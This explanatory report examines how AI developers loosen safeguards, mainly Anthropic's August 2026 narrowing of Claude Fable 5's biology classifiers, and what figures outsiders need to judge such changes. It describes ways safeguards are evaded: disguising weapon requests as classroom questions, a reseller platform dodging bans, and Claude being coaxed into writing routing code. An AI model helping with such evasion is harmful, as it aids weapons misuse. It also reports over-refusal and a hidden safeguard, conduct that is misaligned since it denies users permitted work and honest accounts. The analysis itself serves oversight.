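# What AI developers disclose, and owe, when they loosen safeguards

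## What is an AI safeguard, and what counts as loosening one?

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops people from using an AI model to cause serious harm, or stops the model from causing such harm itself. These harms are mostly help with biological or chemical weapons, help with large cyberattacks, and damaging actions that nobody asked the model to take. Safeguards matter most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put stronger protections around new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

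Loosening a safeguard means changing it so that it blocks less, covers less or commits the developer to less than before. Developers often have good reasons to do this, since a strict safeguard also gets in the way of nurses, students and drug researchers. The term does not imply that anyone is less safe afterwards, which is usually harder to establish than the loosening itself.

### One question, several layers

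Suppose a nursing student asks Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, how manufacturers weaken the measles virus for a vaccine.

The request is first checked by classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag requests or answers they classify as risky. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that on Fable 5 they check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The student's request can therefore be blocked because of text she never typed.

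If a classifier flags her question, Fable 5 does not answer it. The question goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and she sees a notice of the switch and an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic argued when it launched Fable 5 that this fallback serves people far better than an outright refusal. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may block the question too. Companies that build Fable 5 into their own software have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request gets no answer.

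If no classifier fires, the question reaches the model itself. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, partly by having people rate the models' answers and partly by attacking the models and teaching them to resist. These refusals can be brittle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that the company published with its September 2026 model, includes a set of prompts written to trick models into helping with high-risk biology. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood 5.8% of them, and Astra withstood 97.3%. The prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so the 5.8% figure understates how well Sol would do in ordinary use, but it still shows why no developer wants to rely on training alone.

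Classifiers also check the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. OpenAI does this in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, then a slower, specially trained model judges how dangerous the answers are and blocks the most dangerous ones. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside the model while it runs, and pauses the text on the user's screen until a second check has finished.

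Account monitoring continues after the student has her answer. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default to look for attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI escalates accounts that pass certain risk thresholds to automated and sometimes human review, and may then restrict or ban them. It reasons that one bad answer is rarely enough to make a weapon, because an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, and each refusal, block or ban slows the attacker down. OpenAI also adjusts its model's behaviour to the account. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more cautious refusal boundary for users the company considers higher risk in cybersecurity.

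If the student later works for a vaccine manufacturer, she may qualify for trusted access, which means wider use of a model for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a "less restricted version" of the company's services. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is open to vetted organisations, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

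An overarching document, the safety framework, sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A typical framework names a level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice produce a known pathogen, and the protections that must be in place before a model at that level goes on sale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks describe protections for models in use, and nine state conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

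### Why developers stack them

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. If one layer misses one in ten harmful requests and a second layer independently misses one in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred. But if the same disguises fool both layers, they still miss one in ten. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

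How well the stack works in practice is less certain. Bengio and colleagues note that attacks built to break each layer in turn can defeat several at once, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found that attackers succeeded at a high rate. Models released since then have scored much better on their developers' own tests, as Astra's results show. Weakening one layer may therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on whether the layers behind it catch the same requests.

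### How filters go wrong

An airport checkpoint illustrates most of the terms for a filter's mistakes. A false positive occurs when the safeguard stops something harmless, such as a belt buckle that sets off the metal detector. A false negative occurs when it lets something harmful through, such as a ceramic knife that the detector misses. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the safeguard stops. If inspectors send twenty test weapons through and the staff find seventeen, the catch rate is 85%.

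SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran this sort of test on OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In refusing more of those requests, they also refused more harmless ones, 4.7% compared with 1% for Sol.

Biology makes the trade-off unusually awkward because so much of it is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The student's general question is textbook material, but if she asked for the laboratory steps, that would be a dual-use virology request, which Fable 5 still passes to the weaker model. No filter can detect the intention of the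 person typing, so a developer has to decide how much ambiguous material to block, knowing that most of the people asking are honest.

### Five kinds of loosening

A developer can loosen a safeguard by lowering a classifier's sensitivity. In effect, a classifier scores each request for how risky it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's cybersecurity classifiers block anyway. Narrowing this margin, with the classifier otherwise unchanged, blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through.

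A developer can also shorten the list of blocked subjects. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards on Fable 5 had blocked, but still barred it from writing code that exploits them. The classifier may be as sensitive as before, but it covers fewer subjects.

Exemptions lift the rule for some users, usually through trusted access, and leave it in place for the general public. In OpenAI's tests under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a small program demonstrating a security flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The safety of such an exemption depends mainly on the vetting and on what monitoring remains.

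A fourth way to loosen a safeguard is to switch it off in one channel and leave it running in others. People reach the same model through a chat app, a programming interface or another company's cloud, and the protections may differ. OpenAI, for instance, monitors Astra for actions that go beyond a user's instructions, but not in its Chat Completions API, one of its programming interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. This gap is not a loosening, because it has existed since OpenAI introduced the monitoring for customers together with Astra. If OpenAI withdrew the monitor from an interface that already had it, that would be a loosening, and a customer using the chat app would have no way of noticing.

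In the fifth kind of loosening, a developer rewrites its safety framework to promise fewer tests, accept a higher level of risk or turn a firm commitment into an intention. This changes the developer's commitments for its next model but not the model already running, so users see no immediate difference. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include provisions for their own revision, so revising one does not in itself break a promise.

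These kinds often occur together, and developers do not always announce them. A silent update is a change affecting a running system's behaviour that the developer does not publicly disclose.

### When blocking less is not protecting less

A filter can block fewer requests because it has become weaker or because it has become better. Suppose a model receives 10,000 biology questions, ten of them harmful, and its filter blocks nine of the harmful questions and 2,000 harmless ones. The developer could move the threshold so that the filter blocks only 300 harmless questions but catches only seven harmful ones. Or it could retrain the filter to tell the two groups apart more accurately, so that it blocks 300 harmless questions and still catches nine harmful ones. The developer could truthfully announce 85% fewer false positives in both cases, but only the first change reduces protection.

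OpenAI's figures include rough examples of both cases. The scores below come from its biology tests of the models' trained refusals, without the classifiers. Higher is better in every row.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk requests: safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use requests: safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless requests: no needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

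From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals fell sharply and safety fell slightly, as one would expect if the boundary for refusing requests had moved. The drop in safety may be noise, since OpenAI gives no margin of error for it. Astra does better than GPT-5.5 in every row, which moving the boundary cannot explain, so the model must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

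A more accurate filter lets a developer block fewer harmless questions, catch more harmful ones, or do some of both. The developer in the invented case could have kept blocking 2,000 harmless questions and used the extra accuracy to catch the tenth harmful one. Using the whole improvement to block fewer harmless questions was a decision about risk, even though it left protection no weaker than last month.

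Changes to the list of blocked subjects make false positives even harder to count, because whether a block is a mistake depends on what the developer meant to block. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to its decision to allow vulnerability searches. Some of the earlier blocks that look like errors under the new rule were correct under the old one.

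People can agree on every published fact about a change and still disagree about what to call it. When Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 in August 2026, it spoke of reducing false positives, while The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, a news report on the change, spoke of "loosening the biology guardrails". Either description could fit whether or not the new filter protects as well as the old one. The catch rates before and after the change would help show whether it does.

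### Three senses of "owe"

A developer that loosens a safeguard may have obligations to the public under the law or under its own promises. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers also make promises in their frameworks, system cards and public statements, but Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that AI companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. Under the California law, a company that breaks a promise in its framework can also be breaking the law, which gives it a motive to promise less.

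The remaining sense is moral and depends on who bears the risk. When a developer relaxes a biology filter, its customers get more answers and the company gets a more useful product. If the filter then misses a dangerous request, most of the people harmed will never have used the model or had any say in the change. A common view in other fields is that people who expose strangers to a danger owe them at least an honest account of it, even if the law doesn't require one. But overly strict filters also harm people who had no say in them, such as a patient who gets a worse answer about a lab result. A full account of a safeguard can also help the people it is meant to stop, which is OpenAI's stated reason for publishing only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards.

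## What did Anthropic disclose when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with biology safeguards that it openly called too broad. The classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August). On earlier models, the classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons.

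Anthropic gave two reasons for going further with Fable 5. It was concerned that well-resourced groups would use its models for high-risk research, and the models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed AI models built specifically for proteins, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

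Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 first and narrow its safeguards afterwards. It later said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The Next Web described the filter's over-blocking as a running joke and reported that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

In launch week, Anthropic also faced a backlash over a separate safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models without telling users. The company made this safeguard visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs told developers on Anthropic's behalf that the company was also tuning the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. Anyone following Fable 5 closely therefore knew in June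 that a loosening was coming.

### The announcement of 7 August

Anthropic loosened the safeguards on 7 August, five weeks after it restored access to Fable 5, which had been suspended over US export controls. It announced that a rewritten classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic said users would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolbook biology, and healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

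Anthropic disclosed that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. It defined this uplift as capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. It also cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. On the same page, Anthropic disclosed that the model's filter would now block much less.

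Anthropic also described how it made the change. It trains the classifier on data produced from what it calls a constitution, a set of written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to "carve out benign uses in detail" and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested the result. A change in the rules' wording can therefore alter how the classifier treats a whole family of questions, including ones the rules' writers never considered.

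Fable 5 would still hand off requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, instead of answering them. Anthropic therefore told professional biologists and drug developers that the model was not yet usable for their work. The company would also keep a safety margin, like the one in its cybersecurity classifiers.

An illustration in the announcement arranges requests from clearly benign on the left, through dual-use, to clearly harmful on the right. At launch, the classifier's boundary was well inside the benign region. The update moved it to the right, but still short of the dual-use region. Anthropic said it made the change because the classifier had become better at detecting subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions. In effect, Anthropic was claiming that the classifier is more accurate, not just less sensitive.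 That may well be true, but the 85% figure cannot confirm it, because it counts the requests the classifier stopped and provides little information about the harmful ones it missed.

### What the 85% covers

The headline figure applies only to biology. Fable 5 also falls back to the weaker model on requests about cybersecurity and on suspected attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model, so total fallbacks fell by less. According to press reports of the announcement's footnote, they fell by 67%, 55%, 17% and 7%, depending on the product. One outlet misread these reductions as fallback rates, which would mean that two-thirds of requests on one product still went to the weaker model.

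The product figures give a rough idea of who benefited. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and other fallbacks stayed level, dividing each product's percentage fall in total fallbacks by 0.85 gives the share that biology caused before the change. That share would be about 79% on the product with the largest fall and only about 8% on the product with the smallest, whose users would hardly have noticed the change.

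Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it gave 85% as the drop in biology-related fallbacks. In September, when it released Fable 5.1, it wrote that the new safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the August description includes research questions.

Suppose Anthropic had recorded 1,000 biology fallbacks, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on research. Cutting the elementary ones by 85% would remove 680, or 68% of the total. For an 85% cut overall, the classifier would also have to stop flagging 170 of the 200 research requests, which would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance that research still goes to the weaker model. The two descriptions fit together well only if elementary questions had caused nearly all the old fallbacks. This is plausible for a filter that blocked almost everything, but Anthropic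 did not give the breakdown, and one of the descriptions may be loosely worded.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not publish the new rules. Its summary says that learning about biology "in an educational context" should now work and that virology remains blocked. A nursing student's question about how manufacturers weaken the measles virus is both educational and about virology. Only the rules, or a good set of worked examples, would show whether the safeguards block it.

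Anthropic also gave no catch rate for the old classifier or the new one. Instead, it said that, by its own checks, the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on dual-use research. "Generally" is more honest than "always", since no classifier catches everything, but it could describe one that misses one harmful request in a hundred or one that misses one in ten. Readers also can't tell from it whether the old classifier missed fewer. In September Anthropic used a firmer phrase, "robust protection against genuine threats", again without a number.

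Anthropic also did not explain in the announcement whether the 85% comes from real users' questions or from questions staff wrote for testing, or how many of the harmful requests in the verification test were disguised. That number matters because a classifier can do very well on openly harmful questions but badly on disguised ones, and Anthropic warned in the same announcement that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

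Anthropic called the experts diverse but did not give their names, number or fields. They commented on the revised rules before the company produced the training data and retrained the classifier. Unless they came back after that, which Anthropic does not mention, they reviewed only a plan for the classifier and cannot vouch for how the finished one performed.

Anthropic had disclosed more about its cybersecurity classifiers when it launched Fable 5. It reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a paid contest without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. It also reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. In the August announcement about biology, Anthropic wrote that it requires its classifiers to resist jailbreaks, but it did not report how well the new one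 had done.

### A correction, or a matter of trust?

There is a good case that the August change repaired a known fault. Anthropic had conceded at launch that the filter was too broad and had promised to narrow it. The uses it then allowed, such as reading a lab report or studying for an exam, are far from making a weapon. The block on professional biology and drug development also remained, and Anthropic repeated in a 27 August notice about support for scientists that it would continue for Fable models. The Next Web concluded that the company was "moving the fence, not taking it down", although it found the timing striking at a time when scientists had also used AI to design working viruses.

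The case for unease is that Anthropic said misuse of Fable 5 in biology "could potentially be catastrophic", yet asked the public to take its word that the new classifier still stops such misuse. It wrote the rules, chose and ran the tests, and summarised the outcome in one sentence. Customers had also been complaining about the old filter. Only two months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for running a safeguard hidden from users on the same model, which weakens its request for trust.

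Both cases can be right, because one concerns what Anthropic intended and the other concerns what the change did. There is strong evidence that Anthropic meant to correct over-blocking without moving the dual-use line, and the subjects it chose make large accidental damage less likely. Someone who wants laboratory steps for growing a pathogen now has to pass the request off as a clinical or classroom question, which becomes harder as the requests become more technical. But measurement is needed to establish whether the line stayed where it was, and the public has only Anthropic's word on that.

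### Access for professional biologists

The August update did not help researchers whose work is dual-use. Anthropic had planned a separate route for them since June, when it said some biomedical researchers would be able to use the model "in the coming weeks" with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, a form of trusted access that the company developed with the US government. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by the time of its 27 August notice.

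The program turned out to be more cautious than the original plan, because participants still get a model with biology safeguards. Anthropic described a version of Claude Mythos 5.1, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, with biology safeguards designed for professional research and development and all its other safeguards in place. The program also covers the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, again with more permissive biology safeguards. At first, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Since the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic has invited life science researchers to apply for advanced capabilities through the program.

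This exemption loosens the safeguards more than the August update did in one respect, because it opens the subjects that the update left closed. In the September announcement, Anthropic did not say how it checks applicants, what the more permissive safeguards still block, or how many participants it had enrolled.

### The September threat report

Later in the year, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the case studies give evidence about how people try to misuse its models in biology. Anthropic believes that no private company had publicly shared such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological agents, and it did not assert that the scientists involved intended any harm.

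| Research | Date | Claude model | What the biology safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | May 2026 and the following weeks | Not named | Blocked the grant application; editing help on later papers got through |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | May 2026 | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Confined the researcher to the weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Not given | Opus 5 | Did not block |
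| An atlas of venom toxins and a tool for optimising them | Account banned in May 2026 | Not named | Largely did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Account banned in May 2026 | Not named | Largely did not intervene |

None of the five cases involved Fable 5. Four date from May 2026, before Anthropic released the model, and the orthopoxvirus case used Opus 5. Anthropic says the only misuse case in the report that used a Fable or Mythos model was an attempt to copy a model's abilities.

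This is weak evidence that the loosened filter works. The period under review ended in August, so it covered at most a few weeks of the new classifier's use, and Anthropic selected the cases as the most notable it had found. In the chapter on cyberattacks, Anthropic reports that it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, but it makes no equivalent statement about biology.

The cases are more useful as a guide to the difficulties any biology filter faces. In the chikungunya case, a platform that sold covert access to AI models had dozens of life scientists as customers. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set the platform up to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies, and got Claude to write much of the code by presenting the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Later papers from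 the same research described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, although the original proposal had aimed to enhance the virus. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress reports.

In the two toxin cases, the classifier allowed the work by design. It was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds, mostly with a medical aim. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot "simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when it cannot reliably detect the user's intent. The company now believes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users. That supports its decision to keep professional biology blocked on Fable 5 in August. It also means that the public's protection depends on where the classifier draws the line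 between ordinary and professional questions, and Anthropic has not published the rules for drawing it.

The company was somewhat more open about who had checked this report. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says that Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed it before release, and quotes him calling the findings "chilling". Journalists and other researchers can ask Weber what he saw, but they can ask only Anthropic about the August rewrite.

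The orthopoxvirus case is the most relevant to Fable 5, because Fable 5's blocked biology questions go to Opus 5. One customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and dosing. The classifiers allowed it because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus. If the customer had sent the same request to Fable 5 and triggered a fallback, Opus 5 would still have received it. Anthropic says it has since used the findings to improve its safeguards, so Opus 5 may now treat such a request differently.

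## What figures would an outsider need to judge a loosened safeguard?

The number of requests that a filter passes to a weaker model depends on how many requests arrive, how many of them are harmful, and how often the filter flags each kind:

fallbacks = N[hc + (1 − h)f]

Here N is the number of requests, h is the harmful share, c is the catch rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter flags. Most people who ask an AI model about biology mean no harm, so h is tiny and harmless requests make up nearly all the fallbacks. An outsider can therefore use a large drop in total fallbacks, such as the 85% drop Anthropic announced in August, to estimate the change in f, but can learn almost nothing from it about c.

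In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 biology questions, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 90% of the harmless questions and 99% of the harmful ones, causing 900,009 fallbacks. The developer then retrains the filter, which cuts fallbacks by 85%, to about 135,000. The table compares a retrained filter that still catches 99% of harmful questions with one that catches only 80%.

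| | Old filter | Retrained, catches 99% | Retrained, catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions flagged | 899,910 | 134,902 | 134,902 |
| Harmful questions flagged | 99 | 99 | 80 |
| Total fallbacks | 900,009 | 135,001 | 134,982 |
| Cut in fallbacks | – | 85.000% | 85.002% |
| Harmful questions that get through | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The two retrained filters differ by only 19 fallbacks, but one lets through a single harmful question and the other lets through twenty. The weaker filter has the slightly better headline figure. A filter that caught no harmful questions would have cut fallbacks by 85.01%.

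Fallbacks are much easier to count than harmful requests that the filter missed. Each fallback leaves a record, and staff can read a sample to estimate how many were harmless. A missed request looks like any other answered question, so a developer has to measure the catch rate mainly with test requests it already knows to be harmful.

To judge a percentage cut, an outsider also needs to know the starting rate. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But that figure covers all subjects and counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so readers cannot tell from it what share of biology questions the filter blocked. Comparing live traffic before and after a change can also mislead, because people who know that a model blocks biology stop asking about it and may return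 once they hear that the filter has improved. Running the old and new filters on the same set of questions avoids this problem.

### The trade-off between the two errors

A developer can choose the score, or threshold, at which its classifier starts blocking requests, and each threshold gives a different catch rate and false-positive rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve. The curve runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything, where the classifier catches every harmful request but also blocks every harmless one.

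Lowering a filter's sensitivity moves it along its curve of harmful requests caught against false positives, while retraining it on better data can raise the curve, so that it catches more harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate (f) falls while the share of harmful requests caught (c) rises, the curve must have moved.

If both rates fall, the filter may have become more accurate but less protective. In the invented example, suppose the developer had instead turned down the old filter until it flagged 13.5% of harmless questions, and that it then caught only 60% of the harmful ones. The retrained filter catches 80%, so it is clearly better engineered, but it still lets through twenty times as many harmful questions as the old filter did at its original setting.

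The change lets through 765,008 more harmless questions and 19 more harmful ones, or about 40,000 harmless questions for each harmful one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the filter is meant to block. Most people would accept that rate for offensive jokes, but many would reject it for help with pandemic pathogens. Reducing false positives could also improve safety, because staff who review flagged accounts would have far less to search through. Only one in about 9,000 of the old filter's flags was a harmful question, compared with one in about 1,400 or 1,700 for the retrained filters.

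Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in July, when it brought Fable 5 back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the technique behind the US export controls "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

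Outsiders can measure for themselves how often a model answers prompts it should refuse and how often it refuses prompts it should answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, has 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse for the general public and 144 that it should answer, many of them deliberately close to the boundary. The researchers put each prompt to 52 models ten times. They counted a refusal when the developer's system blocked the request or when a panel of three smaller models judged that the answer lacked what the prompt had asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the risky prompts, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted prompts, including many that refused few of the risky ones.

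Gemini 3.1 Pro's filter had become stricter when the researchers retested it in July. It refused 73.5% of risky prompts, up from 45.5%, while the share of permitted prompts it answered had changed by no more than about two percentage points. GPT-5.5's refusals of risky prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, also with almost no change on permitted prompts. Its users may still have benefited in ways the test could not detect, because it already answered nearly all 144 permitted prompts and had little room to improve.

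SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) contains the best public example of what a loosening should look like. Between 29 October and 5 November, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of the 144 permitted prompts to answering 56.7%, or about 28 more, while its refusal rate for risky prompts stayed near 99%. From early October to early November, Grok 4.7 also answered slightly more of the permitted prompts, but its refusal rate for risky ones fell from 88.5% to about 80%. An announcement of "fewer unnecessary blocks" would have been accurate for both models, so an outsider needs both rates to tell the two changes apart.

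The Opus 5.5 result is also indirect evidence about Fable. Anthropic had described Opus 5.5's safeguards as similar to those on Fable 5.1, which it released less than a month after the August update. A refusal rate near 99% therefore suggests that filters of this generation still stop most plainly worded dangerous requests. However, Opus 5.5 is a different model, and there is no comparable score for Fable 5's filter before August.

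### Changing what counts as a mistake

Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content that its rules do not cover, so permitting a subject lowers the count even if the classifier has not improved.

Anthropic attributes part of the 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives on Fable 5.1 to newly permitted vulnerability searches. The software developer paddo (2026) adds in a blog post on the release, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were expected to see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Requests for penetration testing and for work on compiled programs still went to Opus 4.8.

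Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old filter flagged 1,000 requests from honest programmers. Of these, 500 were vulnerability searches, which the old rules prohibited, and 500 were ordinary debugging, which the filter flagged by mistake. The developer then permits the searches and improves the filter slightly, so it flags only 400 of the debugging requests.

Counted under the new rules, false positives have fallen 60%, from 1,000 to 400. Counted under the old rules, they have fallen 20%, from 500 to 400, and the filter now lets through 500 requests that it used to block as intended. Both percentages are correct, but the 60% measures the change customers will notice, while the 20% measures how much the classifier has improved at its original job.

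New rules can raise the catch rate in the same way. If the old filter often missed vulnerability searches, taking them off the list of prohibited requests removes those misses from the score. The cleanest fix is to score both filters under both sets of rules, which takes four pairs of error rates instead of two. Anthropic also rewrote its rules for the August biology update, so the 85% may reflect both a better classifier and a narrower range of prohibited requests. The company said dual-use research stayed blocked, which limits how much that range can have narrowed.

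### How many tests are enough?

Even a published catch rate is only an estimate. If a filter's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent harmful test requests is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when m is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So a filter that catches all 300 requests in a test could still have a miss rate of just under 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A filter that misses one harmful request in 200 on average would catch all 300 about 22% of the time.

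Comparing two filters can take many more tests. If a loosening doubles the miss rate from 1% to 2%, a developer would need about 2,300 harmful test requests per filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It could use fewer by giving both filters the same requests and looking at those where they disagree. A drop in the catch rate from 99% to 80%, as in the invented example, would be obvious after about a hundred requests. A developer that reports "no change" should therefore give the number of tests, because a test of only 50 requests could miss a large loss.

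The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, so asking one question ten times does not count as ten tests. A filter's misses are also spread unevenly. Marshall and colleagues found that, on the four models that refused risky prompts most often, a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the wrongly answered prompts. These models answered up to 83% of the prompts in that theme while refusing about 95% of risky prompts overall. Someone who wanted help with that subject would have met little resistance. The researchers published the size of the gap but withheld the theme's name for safety, which shows that a developer can break down its results without directing anyone to the weak spot.

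### Attackers who keep trying

BioTIER uses direct questions with no follow-up, so it is a fair test of how a filter handles ordinary use. But a person determined to get help with a weapon can learn from each refusal and try again. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance could be lower, because a developer may ban the account first, or much higher, because attackers do not choose their attempts at random.

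A filter's catch rate per request, however high, is a poor guide to how well it will withstand a patient attacker. According to Raconteur, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated 22 models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about one for every 29 attempts, yet every model proved vulnerable.

Results from adversarial testing are more useful when they include how much effort the testers made. paddo reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing team, spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying and failing to get a working software exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The team did obtain four exploits in tests that were not limited to that model. The result gives some sense of how hard the safeguard is to beat, but it depends heavily on what the testers were allowed to do. A developer that loosens a filter could repeat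 the test with the same team, time and tools, and publish both results.

The tests also need to cover the fallback model, which may answer requests that the classifier catches. The Fable 5.1 system card describes one set of attack tests in which 64% of requests went to the fallback model. Every successful attack came from one of that model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. These tests covered attacks on an AI agent's security, not biology, where a less capable model's help should be less dangerous. Still, the classifier's catch rate overstates protection if the fallback model provides some of what the attacker wanted.

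Testing only the complete system can also mislead, because a strong layer can hide a weak one. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), all versions with full production safeguards refused a set of requests for help with getting round biosecurity screening. When SecureBio tested an early version without the separate classifiers, the model itself rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The complete system scored the same before and after this fix, so an outsider who saw only that score could not have known that the early version relied on a single layer.

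### What developers publish now

Anthropic's announcements about Fable have usually given a number for blocks but described protection only in words, and its November release did the same. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology.

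| Change | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| July: stricter cybersecurity filter on Fable 5 | Flagged more often in coding | One known technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August: looser biology filter on Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Filter would "still generally trigger" |
| September: Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity | "Robust protection against genuine threats" |
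| November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks overall | Safeguards as robust as on Fable 5.1 |

The only catch rate in the table comes from the change that made a filter stricter. It covers a single technique that Anthropic had particular reason to show it could stop, so it would be unfair to expect an exact equivalent for all of biology. But the company has shown that it can measure and publish such a figure when it wants to.

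Comparing each version only with the one before also makes a long series of changes hard to follow. If Fable 5.1 started from the level reached by the August update, a further 40% cut would leave biology blocks at about 9% of their launch level. The catch rate could also fall by a percentage point or two with each release, too little for a modest test to detect, and the company could honestly describe each version as being as robust as the last. A comparison with the launch version would show the total loss.

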